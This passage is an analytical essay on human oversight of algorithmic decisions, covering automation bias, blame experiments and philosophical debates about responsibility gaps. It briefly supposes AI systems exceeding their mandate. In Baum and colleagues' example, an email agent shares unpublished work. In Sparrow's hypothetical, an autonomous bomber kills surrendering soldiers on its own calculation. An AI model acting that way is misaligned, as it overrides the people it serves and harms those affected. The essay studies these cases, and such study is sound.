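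Both experiments included far more errors than a reviewer would normally see, which probably makes their results too optimistic. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a target object in simulated baggage images. When half the images contained one, people missed 7 per cent of the targets. When 1 per cent did, they missed 30 per cent. If the five reviewers in the table missed errors at that rate, 2.4 of the 8 would get through even if they checked every file properly. Improving the program would reduce the number of errors but could make each remaining one easier to miss. Real reviewers may try harder than participants in an experiment, though, because participants know that nobody will lose a home if they are careless.

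People may also defer to any advice that looks competent, whether it comes from a machine or a person. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran experiments in the Netherlands with 605 and 904 participants and found that participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. If people do defer in this way, automation bias would be less distinctive, but that wouldn't help Marta's claimant. It would also be a reason to doubt the AI Act's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric identification, unless the second person cannot see the first one's conclusion.

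The best-known recent evidence on loss of skill comes from Polish hospitals. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 after it. The study was not randomised, so other changes over the same months, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the drop. But Bainbridge would have predicted the result, and it is a problem for Article 26 because an overseer who is competent when appointed may not stay competent.

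Adding a person can even make the results worse. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was the stronger partner, presumably because people overruled it at the wrong times. Overseers often supervise systems that outperform them in this way. Results varied widely, though, and an overseer can still be worth having if the few errors she catches are the most harmful ones.

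### Green's case against oversight policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight does damage when overseers can't do the job. He surveyed 41 policies and found that some restricted decisions made solely by automated systems, some stressed that officials kept their discretion, and others called for "meaningful" human involvement. In his view, all three approaches depend on abilities that people mostly lack.

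Human oversight policies can do damage by legitimising flawed systems and moving accountability to frontline workers who had no say in choosing them. Suppose an agency wants a tool with known problems, perhaps inaccuracy or racial bias. Critics might stop the tool if it decided alone, but the agency replies that a human will review every output, and the tool goes into use with its problems unfixed. When it later harms someone, the vendor and the agency can point out that a human made the final decision.

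In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing even though the company kept its method secret. The court allowed this partly because the score would not decide the sentence alone and judges were free to disagree with it.

Htin describes how a social worker who overrides a risk score before a tragedy is blamed for ignoring the data, while one who follows a biased score is blamed for the bias. He argues that a regulator who requires a task people cannot reliably perform is in effect requiring a breach of duty. That overstates the individual overseer's duties under the AI Act, whose oversight articles bind the provider and the deployer. A court could still hold an overseer to the same standard in a negligence case.

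Many experiments support Green's claim that people oversee algorithms badly. His claim that an agency would have rejected a tool if it couldn't promise human review is much harder to establish, since we rarely see what an agency would have done without that option. Green would keep human oversight, but he wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan and can refuse it. Under this proposal, Marta's city would have had to test whether someone could spot a false match in a minute, and any fair test would have shown that she couldn't.

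### What is the human for?

Part of the trouble is that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what she should contribute. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call one common assumption the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The assumption is that adding a person to a machine gives you the strengths of both. They distinguish nine roles that a human in the loop might have:

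- A corrective role means catching errors and bias, or adjusting for unusual circumstances.
- A resilience role means taking over or shutting the system down when it fails.
- A justificatory role means giving reasons for a decision.
- A dignitary role means sparing the affected person the indignity of having only a machine decide about them.
- An accountability role means being someone to hold liable or censure.
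- A stand-in role means serving as proof that the organisation has done something, or as a symbol of human values.
- A friction role means slowing the process down.
- A "warm body" role means keeping a human in a job.
- An interface role means helping people to deal with the system.

The roles need different working conditions and can conflict. The AI Act's list of abilities mostly describes corrective and resilience roles, while the GDPR's right to reach a human and express one's point of view is closer to a justificatory or dignitary role. An official who spends an hour hearing a claimant's appeal may fill a dignitary role well even if she never improves the program's error rate. A reviewer in a friction role needs permission to work slowly, which Marta did not have because she had to meet an hourly target.

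The accountability role stands out because it is so easy for an organisation to fill. Our reviewer can correct only a fraction of the errors in 72 seconds a case, but she can sign for all of them. If the city needs her mainly as a name to hold responsible, a quota of 400 cases a day serves that purpose. Crootof and her co-authors do not say that every accountability role is unfair, and someone with real authority over a system could reasonably take one. But if an employer gives someone a corrective role without the time to perform it, she is left with only the accountability role, even if her job description says otherwise.

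### Oversight that someone has designed and tested

Researchers who study oversight know most of this evidence and have not given up on oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written after a 2025 seminar in Germany, about twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law set out what oversight needs in order to work. They concede that it fails easily and that a badly designed version can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person in place has no value in itself.

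They list preconditions that an organisation can check before it appoints anyone. To monitor a system, overseers need the relevant information, a realistic chance of noticing it, and the knowledge to interpret it. To intervene, they need skill, authority, and a course of action that is feasible in the time available. Marta had the authority, but not the information or the time to look for it. A city that checked this list before launch would have found both problems before anyone was evicted.

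Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into at least three layers. Someone like Marta works in the real-time layer, checking single outputs. Developers or analysts in the systemic layer look for patterns across many cases and change the system. A compliance layer enforces legal and contractual obligations. An analyst who noticed that claimants with common surnames kept winning their appeals could tighten the matching rule and prevent hundreds of errors, including errors in files no reviewer would have opened.

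The researchers applied their template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two designated overseers might each leave the job to the other. The template can therefore expose a design fault on paper. The researchers did not measure whether it reduces errors, so the claim that designed oversight works needs other evidence.

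There is some evidence that overseers can catch a system's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers used a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. Unlike Marta, the workers had other information about the family to check the score against.

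Interface design can help too. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that made people think first, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. In the experiment, which had 199 participants, the designs that made people think first reduced overreliance on the AI, but participants liked them least. A manager who chooses review software by staff satisfaction or speed may therefore choose a design that leaves staff more prone to overreliance.

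A simple test may be the most useful. Many airports check their baggage screeners by adding fake weapons to the X-ray images of real bags. The city could likewise slip 50 known errors into our reviewer's queue over a month. If she caught 10, the city would know that she stops about a fifth of the errors. It could then add staff, improve the flags or withdraw the program, but it could no longer plausibly present her as an effective safeguard.

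Case-by-case review is even less practical when the system is an AI agent, which plans and carries out many steps towards a goal. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves each reply, she might as well not have the agent. If she looks only at monthly patterns, she may learn too late that it has been sharing unpublished work. They propose that she write rules in advance, along with conditions for when the agent must stop and ask her to intervene, and then inspect its record and revise the rules.

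Their proposal is a philosophical argument, and nobody has yet shown that it prevents more harm than review does. Rules written in advance can also fail, as the vendor's matching rule did. But the proposal would have people do the main work of oversight before the system runs, when they have more than 72 seconds to think.

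## Whom do people blame when a human and a machine fail together?

Psychologists understand fairly well why overseers miss errors, but people who hear about the accident afterwards may not take those reasons into account. Elish inferred from a handful of famous accidents that the public blames the operator and goes easy on the machine. Researchers can test that idea more directly with experiments that describe the same accident several times and change only whether a human or a machine made each mistake.

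### Two drivers and a pedestrian

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran five studies in which people read about cars that killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a backup, whose job was to watch and step in if the main driver made a mistake. Either could be a human or a machine. A human backing up a machine resembles someone using Tesla's Autopilot. A machine backing up a human resembles Toyota's Guardian, which can override the driver in an emergency.

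In one kind of crash, the main driver correctly stayed in lane and the backup swerved into the pedestrian, so only the backup made a mistake. In the other, both made mistakes, as the main driver headed towards the pedestrian and the backup failed to swerve. Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was, and how far each had caused the death, on scales up to 100.

The first study had 786 American participants from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The averages below come from the preprint, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*. Each average combines blame and causation ratings because participants rated the two almost the same, which supports the concern that people hear "cause" as "blame".

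| Main driver and backup | Who made a mistake | Main driver's rating | Backup's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, machine | Machine only | 19 | 84 |
| Machine, human | Human only | 16 | 87 |
| Human, machine | Both | 78 | 53 |
| Machine, human | Both | 57 | 73 |
| Human, human | Both | 74 | 74 |
| Machine, machine | Both | 68 | 69 |

When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the human more, as Elish would expect.

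But the last two rows complicate the idea that the human absorbs the machine's blame. A human backup got about the same blame rating beside a machine (73) as beside another human (74). A human main driver got 78 beside a machine and 74 beside another human, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The machine's rating was 11 to 15 points lower when its partner was human, so participants blamed the machine less without clearly blaming the person more. This was possible because they rated each driver separately, and the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total.

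The second study, with 779 participants, included a fully automated car. When that car failed to avoid the pedestrian, the machine or its maker got a rating of about 76. The rating was just under 60 when the car made the same mistake and a human backup also failed to act. These figures suggest that a manufacturer could reduce its share of the blame by putting a person in the car, even if that person did not prevent any crashes.

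The discount may be reasonable. If a car has no human driver, its maker presumably has to answer for everything that went wrong, but if there is a human backup, the maker has to answer for only one of the two mistakes. Participants who had the company in mind when they rated the machine could therefore have been consistent. Awad and colleagues note that people gave similar ratings to the car and to the company, which fits this reading, but they leave the cause of the effect open. Participants in their preprint judged the human and the machine about equally competent, which is evidence that they were not simply excusing the worse driver.

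### The effect shrinks

When both human and machine made a mistake, the gap in blame between them was about 17 points in the first two studies. It was less than 4 points in the third, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. The fourth study presented the crash to 375 people as a realistic newspaper article and found a gap of 11 points. The fifth repeated the fourth with 2,000 people chosen to represent the US population, and the gap fell to 2.6 points.

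The gap is unlikely to be chance in a sample of 2,000, but it is tiny next to ratings in the sixties. Awad and colleagues point out that 33 of 40 demographic subgroups blamed the human more. But the subgroups overlap (a retired married woman counts in at least three), so this is much weaker evidence than 33 independent results.

The researchers warn that juries may let manufacturers off lightly when a driver also made a mistake, and suggest that federal law should set safety standards for these cars instead. The size of the gap matters here because a bias of 17 points would be a serious problem for a jury system, while one of 2.6 points might disappear after expert testimony and an afternoon of deliberation. Mock-juror studies of doctors who use AI come closer to courtroom conditions. The researchers' historical argument is better. Before the 1960s, American carmakers largely escaped liability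 for injuries to people in their cars because people blamed the driver, and it took regulation to make carmakers design cars that protected people in a crash.

The studies also never gave the human less time or worse information, though such limits are central to the moral crumple zone. Participants read that the backup could have swerved and killed nobody. We therefore don't know whether the same people would have excused a driver who had half a second to react. We also can't say they were wrong to rate the human backup 73, since a backup who could have saved the pedestrian and didn't may well deserve it.

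### When the machine gets more of the blame

In the first row of the table, people blame the machine far more than the human beside it. Awad and colleagues think the public is most likely to overreact to crashes like this, in which a safety system overrides a driver who was doing nothing wrong. In their preprint, they cited earlier studies suggesting that people judge robots more harshly than humans for the same decision, but by 2020 they were citing others that suggested the reverse. They also cited a finding that people lose trust in an algorithm faster than in a human after the same error. People can stop trusting a tool such as a thermometer without blaming it, so this finding is weak evidence about blame.

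What people call the machine can also matter. Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from Boston Consulting Group ran an experiment in which managers reviewed documents attributed to an AI tool, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 or a human employee, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone*. The documents were identical and contained planted errors. SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) reports that 1,261 human-resources and finance managers took part and that the researchers considered 813 responses reliable.

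Calling the AI an employee made little difference across the whole sample, but it did affect managers whose companies had already made AI agents a formal part of the organisation. In that group, the label lowered the share of accountability that went to the manager by about 9 percentage points and raised the AI's share by about 8, according to a passage of the paper in Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI*. SUCCESS reports that these managers also monitored the AI employee's work 16 per cent less intensively.

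The result is the opposite of a moral crumple zone, but the subgroup was probably small. About 23 per cent of the managers surveyed said that their company listed AI agents on its organisation chart. If the same was true of the 813 reliable responses, the finding rests on fewer than 200 people divided among three labels. Companies that list AI agents this way may also differ from others in ways unrelated to the label.

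### How responsible do overseers feel?

The managers in that experiment were partly judging themselves, and people can see their own responsibility differently from how others see it. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone. They watched ten 40-second videos, each ending in an emergency such as bad weather. Six possible actions then appeared, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

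An AI assistant greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or only one, depending on their group. On the first nine flights, the remaining actions always included the correct one. On the tenth, every action led to a crash in every group. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that they, the system and its developer were each responsible for the crash.

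People who had only one available action felt clearly less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it, which roughly matches the control and knowledge conditions. Surprisingly, people with two, four and six actions did not differ in how responsible they felt, so a second option was enough to restore the feeling of responsibility.

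Ratings of the developer's responsibility stayed about the same across the groups, so the lost responsibility did not pass to the developer. The result for the AI is less clear. According to the paper's summary, ratings of its responsibility did not change either, but the detailed results include a statistically significant difference between people with one action and people with six, though it was much weaker than the change in how participants judged themselves.

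None of the participants could have saved the tenth drone by choosing a different action. Those who had two or more actions to choose from felt responsible anyway, presumably because they thought another choice might have worked. An organisation could therefore make an overseer *feel* responsible by adding a second button, even if neither button helps. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices".

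Their results also present designers with a trade-off, because the only restriction that made the drone safer was the one that left its overseer feeling less responsible. People with one available action made better decisions than the others, while cutting the list from six actions to four or two did not measurably improve accuracy. The researchers ask whether the law should require a human at all in cases like the single-action one, where she contributes little to safety and has no real choice.

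Marta could only approve or reject, so her position was much like that of the people with a single action. Participants in the experiment rejected everything in fewer than 2 per cent of their decisions. If Marta felt as they did, she would have felt less responsible for the eviction than a reviewer with real alternatives, but the city would still have disciplined her.

The participants were online recruits with presumably little experience of drones, and no real parcels were at stake. A professional overseer with years of training might feel responsible even with only one button to press. The questionnaire also left out the organisation that runs the drone. In a real company, somebody would have decided that seven seconds was enough, but participants could not hold that person responsible.

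### What business leaders answer

Companies now have to settle these questions for AI agents. Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026) presents the latest edition of a yearly study by the Wharton School and the research firm GBK Collective. The study surveyed 1,416 leaders and employees of US enterprises, according to Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026). More than 1,000 of them were business leaders.

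Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports on a survey that asked leaders who is responsible when an AI system makes a consequential error. About a quarter named the employee using the system, another quarter named that employee's manager, and a similar share named the company's risk team. About 10 per cent named the vendor, and about as many were unsure. So about three in four placed responsibility inside the company, but most of them did not choose the employee closest to the mistake.

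Many of these answers may have been improvised. According to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, Jeremy Korst, one of the study's leaders, told Bloomberg that when he asks senior executives who is accountable, they most often say they have never thought about it. The study's question also described no particular error, so someone who pictured a careless employee and someone who pictured a defective product could give different answers without disagreeing.

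A second survey asked whom people *expect* to be held responsible. Estado de Minas' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026) describes a May 2026 poll of 1,001 senior US technology executives. Three in four thought IT leaders would have to answer if an AI agent broke company policy, exposed data or harmed a customer, more than twice the share who expected the vendor to. Nearly a quarter thought they would have to resign or step aside after a serious public incident.

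Yet the executives also reported that other departments and employees had launched a third of the agents without IT supervision. If they are right about all this, they would be liability sponges for failures in which they had no direct part, because they run the department. However, Workato, which commissioned the poll, sells software for controlling AI agents and stands to benefit from their fears.

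### Is it really the nearest human?

Together, these studies suggest that people tend to blame the nearest human in some cases, but not as a general rule. In the car experiments, blame depended most on whether a driver had made a mistake. Participants did not reliably blame a driver more for being the backup, with the last chance to prevent the death, and in the second study they blamed the backup about 7 points less. That counts against the suggestion by Porter and colleagues that people blame the operator because she was meant to be the last safeguard.

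It doesn't count against their other suggestion, that people blame the operator because they can see her. Everyone in the car experiments learned what both drivers had done, but someone who reads about an accident in a newspaper may know only that a pilot pulled back on a stick or that a reviewer clicked "approve". An experiment could test this directly by hiding the machine's mistake from half of the participants and revealing it later. The effect could well be larger than 2.6 points.

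The studies also address different questions that are easy to confuse. Awad and colleagues measured whom observers blame, while Faas and colleagues measured who feels responsible. The Wharton question, as worded in Báo Hà Tĩnh, was about who *should* be responsible, and the technology executives predicted what their companies would do.

A real incident shows how much the answers can differ. In a story retold in Entrepreneur, an employee at a large US retailer used AI to automate customer emails. Because of a mistake in the instructions, the system sent false refund and cancellation notices to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. Colleagues might blame the employee because he wrote the instructions. He might feel little responsibility if he had expected the system to ask before sending. His manager might be the one who should answer for the failure if she had let him connect the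 system to the whole customer list without a test. Deciding who should answer for it would require applying the control and knowledge conditions to each of them, which a poll of their colleagues cannot do.

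## Is anyone morally responsible when a learning machine causes harm?

There may be nobody behind a failure who meets both the control and knowledge conditions. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether machines that learn will make this common. The dispute matters to overseers because when nobody is responsible for a harm, an organisation can blame someone like Marta.

An engineer chose the matching rule in Marta's first program, so there was somebody to ask about it. Suppose the city replaces it with a program that learns from old fraud cases and keeps adjusting as reviewers accept or reject its recommendations. After some months, it treats frequent changes of bank account as a sign of fraud. It recommends stopping payments to Ines, who has changed banks three times in a year to keep her money from a violent ex-husband. Marta sees a high risk score and approves the recommendation,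 and Ines falls behind on her rent. No one at the vendor or the city decided that changing banks was suspicious.

### Matthias's argument from control

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts with how we assign responsibility for ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies how a device will behave, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for what follows. If the device doesn't behave as specified, the manufacturer is responsible instead. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

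This works because somebody can predict what the machine will do. Matthias argues that with learning machines, there may be no such person. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between suitable alternatives in light of them.
2. Learning machines change their own rules as they run, so their makers and operators can neither predict nor prevent some of the harm.
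3. The machine is not a moral agent, so it cannot be responsible either.
4. Nobody else had more control than the makers and operators.
5. For some of the harm, therefore, no one is responsible.

Matthias takes the first premise from earlier work on free will, devotes most of the paper to the second, and leaves the third and fourth unstated.

He supports the second premise by tracing how programmers have gradually lost control. Someone who writes a conventional program line by line can inspect, explain and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its trainers have to infer its behaviour from tests. A reinforcement learning system tries out actions and adjusts according to the results, so it has to make mistakes in order to learn. If it does this while in service, even thorough test results may soon be out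 of date.

Matthias imagines lifts in an office tower that adapt to traffic in this way. One day an executive waits half an hour for a lift on the 34th floor and misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will become close to optimal in the long run, but it could not have predicted or prevented that particular wait.

He also doubts an overseer would solve the problem. The machine may work too fast for her to follow, or have better information than she does. In some cases, such as a program that diagnoses cancer where there is no pathologist, an expert who could check every result would make the machine unnecessary. He doesn't expect people to give up such machines either.

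Matthias's examples make the gap look less new than he suggests. In one, a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars rover because of a sandstorm and a slow radio link. The rover hasn't learned anything, yet nobody is responsible for the loss, and Matthias says that society bears the cost. He needs to explain why blameless accidents are worse when a learning machine causes them. He points out that such cases are multiplying, and that the usual ways of assigning responsibility would be unjust because nobody has enough control over the machine. The technician also lacked enough control over the rover, so the main difference is how many such cases there will be.

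Many current systems also stop learning before they go into service. A developer trains a model, fixes its weights and releases it, and so can at least test the version that people will use. The weights may still be hard to interpret, but the part of premise 2 about rules that change during operation does not apply to these systems.

### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to a case in which having no one to hold responsible seems intolerable. An aircraft controlled by an AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. There is no malfunction or targeting error. The AI may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should face trial when an AI does it.

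Sparrow rules out the programmers unless they were negligent. If they warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the buyers took on that risk. More importantly, an autonomous system can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer is a harder case, because an officer who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target. Sparrow concedes that the same may hold for an autonomous weapon that is merely unpredictable. He thinks the comparison fails once the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence the attack but don't determine it.

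The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that it makes sense to hold something responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment must involve suffering of a kind that could move us to sympathy. No existing or planned weapon can suffer like that. A machine that could would be a moral person, and armies would gain nothing by sending it to die in a soldier's place.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but don't understand enough to answer for what they do. He also holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes. He concludes that deploying such weapons would be unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer who would take the blame. That officer would be what Elish and Hwang, eight years later, called a liability sponge.

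He thinks requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem only for a time. Combat is getting faster, enemies can jam radio links, and an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may rely on a display where an AI has marked each object as friend or foe. If the display is wrong, the pilot is in much the same position as Marta.

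Critics have focused on the idea of a machine that chooses but cannot answer for its choices. Michael Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* contends that Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent assumption. One way to see the difficulty is to ask where the weapon's choices come from. If they result from its design, training and orders, which all come from people, the artillery comparison seems to hold. But if the choices are truly the weapon's own, it starts to look like an agent that could answer for itself.

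Sparrow needs something in between, so his argument relies heavily on the comparison with child soldiers. They show that a being with a mind can be in that position, but it is much less clear that a machine without one can be. He admits that the sense in which the weapon "could" attack the wrong target "must remain somewhat mysterious". He also accepts that the autonomous weapons of his day were still like other long-range weapons that may go astray, so his argument doesn't establish a responsibility gap for them.

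The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the claim, which depends on premise 3, that there would be nobody to punish. "Punishing" a robot could well serve a purpose if it improved the robot's behaviour. But engineers already retrain faulty systems, and the families of the dead soldiers would probably not regard retraining as an answer.

### The retribution gap

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), moved the discussion from war to everyday accidents and separated two problems that Matthias had treated together. The first is that when a robot injures someone, the usual rules of negligence may not require anyone to pay compensation, because nobody could reasonably have foreseen the injury. The second is that there may be nobody who deserves punishment. Lawmakers can solve the first problem with strict liability or an insurance fund, but they cannot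 solve the second as easily.

Danaher cites evidence that people want to punish wrongdoers even at a cost to themselves, and that they tend to punish in proportion to blame. As robots do more of our work, they will cause more harm, and people will look for someone to punish. But a robot lacks the mental capacities that make blame appropriate. Its makers will often have shown no intention, recklessness or gross negligence, and Danaher thinks that ordinary negligence does not justify retribution. Any remaining blame will be divided among a large team, leaving little for each member. The result is a "retribution gap" between people's desire to punish and the supply of people who deserve punishment.

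A strict retributivist could reply that nothing has gone wrong, since no guilty person escapes punishment. Danaher accepts this, but worries about what people will do when their desire to punish goes unsatisfied. They may punish a scapegoat, or lose faith in courts that never find a culprit. Manufacturers might design robots to attract blame, since people are more willing to hold a machine responsible when it looks human.

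He considers making senior managers answer for the robots their company releases, as military commanders answer for their troops. Managers would know in advance that they were accepting this responsibility, but the military precedent is discouraging. The Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita was executed in 1946 for crimes committed by troops he had lost contact with, and he allegedly did not know about the crimes.

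Danaher's prediction about scapegoats fits Marta's case, but the desire for a human culprit may be weaker than he supposes. In the car experiments by Awad and colleagues, participants readily blamed a machine when it alone made a mistake, though some may have had the manufacturer in mind.

Steven Kraaijeveld's *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) questions whether we should trust the desire for retribution. A debunking argument explains where an intuition comes from in a way that gives us reason to doubt it. For example, if people evolved an urge to punish because it helped groups cooperate, the strength of that urge is little evidence that anyone deserves punishment when a robot causes harm. This removes one reason for trying to satisfy the desire, but it doesn't refute Danaher's psychological claim.

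### Four gaps in one stopped payment

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias and Sparrow examined only one of four kinds of missing responsibility. All four could arise when the city stops Ines's payments.

A *culpability gap* arises when something goes wrong but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. The vendor's engineers didn't know what the program had learned, the city's managers relied on the vendor's tests, and Marta had only a score and about a minute to decide. If those excuses are good, nobody deserves blame, even though together they could have prevented the harm.

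Moral accountability is a person's duty to explain her reasons and actions to others. When Ines asks Marta why her payments stopped, Marta would like to tell her but knows only that the score was high. This is a *moral accountability gap*, and it would exist even if Ines didn't want to blame anyone.

A *public accountability gap* concerns what public bodies owe to citizens. When a councillor asks how the program flags people as suspicious, the city's officials cannot explain, because in practice the criteria now depend on data analysts at a private company. The council can question its own officials far more easily than it can question the company's staff.

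An *active responsibility gap* exists before anything goes wrong, when people with a duty to prevent harm from the systems they build or use don't recognise that duty, or lack the ability or motivation to act on it. The vendor's engineers measured how much fraud the program caught, but none of them thought it was their job to ask which innocent people behave like fraudsters.

Closing one gap can help close another. If Marta's screen listed the factors behind each score, she could explain the decision to Ines. She would also know that the score depended on changes of bank account, and would have less excuse for approving the next case without asking about them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore doubt that either explainable software or a new liability rule would be enough on its own. They want designers to build the whole arrangement around meaningful human control, which requires a system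 to respond to relevant human reasons.

They also deny that machine learning created the culpability gap, since bureaucracies and companies had long produced such gaps through the problem of many hands. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, likewise finds that responsibility gaps arise where the operator's interface, the organisation and the law meet when drone swarms are used in disaster response. Longo warns that blame tends to fall on the nearest operator unless the organisation sets out who answers for what.

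### Can a kind of failure be foreseeable when the particular case is not?

Nobody predicted that the program would stop Ines's payments, but the vendor should have expected it to flag some harmless habit as a sign of fraud. This casts doubt on Matthias's second premise, that makers and operators cannot foresee the harm.

Suppose tests show that the program wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of honest claimants, and the city has 10,000 of them. The vendor can then expect the program to wrongly flag about 20 people, even though it cannot name any of them in advance. If the errors are independent of one another, the chance that the program wrongly flags nobody is about one in 500 million. Anyone who saw those figures and still launched the program could not credibly call the harm unforeseeable.

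Matthias anticipates this objection in a footnote. He writes that a statistic does not guarantee that a machine will be free of errors and is therefore "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". The statistic doesn't identify the next victim, but a drunk driver can't tell which journey will end in a death either, and we still hold him responsible if one does. Matthias also concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* adaptive lifts if it failed to advertise their dangers properly. He calls that a different point, but it matters more in Ines's case than whether anyone predicted the particular error.

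Whether anyone is responsible depends on how we describe the kind of failure. If we describe it as "the program may make mistakes", anyone who used software could be responsible for almost anything it did. If we describe it as "the program will stop Ines's payments because she changed banks three times", no one could have foreseen it. From a fair description, a careful person could have worked out what precaution to take. "The program may treat the habits of people in trouble as signs of fraud" meets that test, because a careful person could have seen the need to try the program on such people's files and to ask claimants for an explanation before stopping their money.

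Courts have faced a similar question. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The workmen could not have foreseen an explosion, but they could have foreseen that a lamp might burn a child, and the House of Lords held that this was enough for liability.

An unpredictable output does not by itself remove responsibility, but it changes what people are responsible for. Here, they are responsible for exposing claimants to a known kind of risk without adequate precautions. Not everyone is equally responsible. Devitt, writing about military teams of humans and AI, holds that a person who lacked information isn't blameworthy unless her own actions kept her from having it. A vendor that skipped the tests could not use that excuse, but Marta could if nobody had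 shown her the results.

Some gaps would remain. A failure may be one that no careful person would have foreseen. More often, people will foresee the risk, take every reasonable precaution and go ahead because the benefits outweigh it. The designers of Matthias's cancer program set it to err towards false alarms because missing a cancer is usually worse. Some healthy patients will therefore get a frightening diagnosis. These diagnoses may be nobody's fault, but the people who chose that balance can still explain and defend it.

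### Control through a machine

Other philosophers argue that someone can control an outcome without predicting exactly what the machine will do. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that the case for a gap wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. If a weapon would do the harm when a commander deployed it and not when she held it back, she has an important kind of control, even though the weapon selects the target. This argument also attacks premise 2, but it appeals to control rather than foresight. It has the advantage of treating weapons like soldiers, whose commanders don't choose every target either.

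MacIntosh (2017) makes a similar point more bluntly. People have long deputised agents they don't directly control, and morality and law have well-established ways of dealing with this. In MacIntosh's view, robots add little philosophical difficulty, apart from the question of which tasks we can responsibly give to machines with limited abilities.

In 2018, Sven Nyholm questioned how independent these machines are. A self-driving car can act in a limited sense, but it pursues goals that people have set, and under their supervision. Nyholm treats this as a collaboration in which the humans are in charge, so we should ask who supervises the machine, who can stop it and who can change how it works. If a manufacturer monitors its cars and updates their software remotely, the answer may be the manufacturer rather than the person in the driver's seat.

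These are strong replies to Sparrow, but control is only one of the two conditions. A commander whose supplier hid the test results could have control in Himmelreich's sense and still have an excellent excuse. Nyholm's account also gives little support for blaming an overseer whose supervision is nominal. Marta may officially supervise the program, but she can't retrain it or switch it off, so his questions point mainly to the people who can.

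### Would a gap be so bad?

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Peter Königs accepts for the sake of argument Matthias's conclusion that gaps may occur, but denies that it is alarming. He asks the pessimists to specify when gaps occur and to explain why anyone should worry about them. He is not convinced by the usual reasons for alarm, which are that people will behave badly if nobody is responsible and that a just war requires someone to be responsible.

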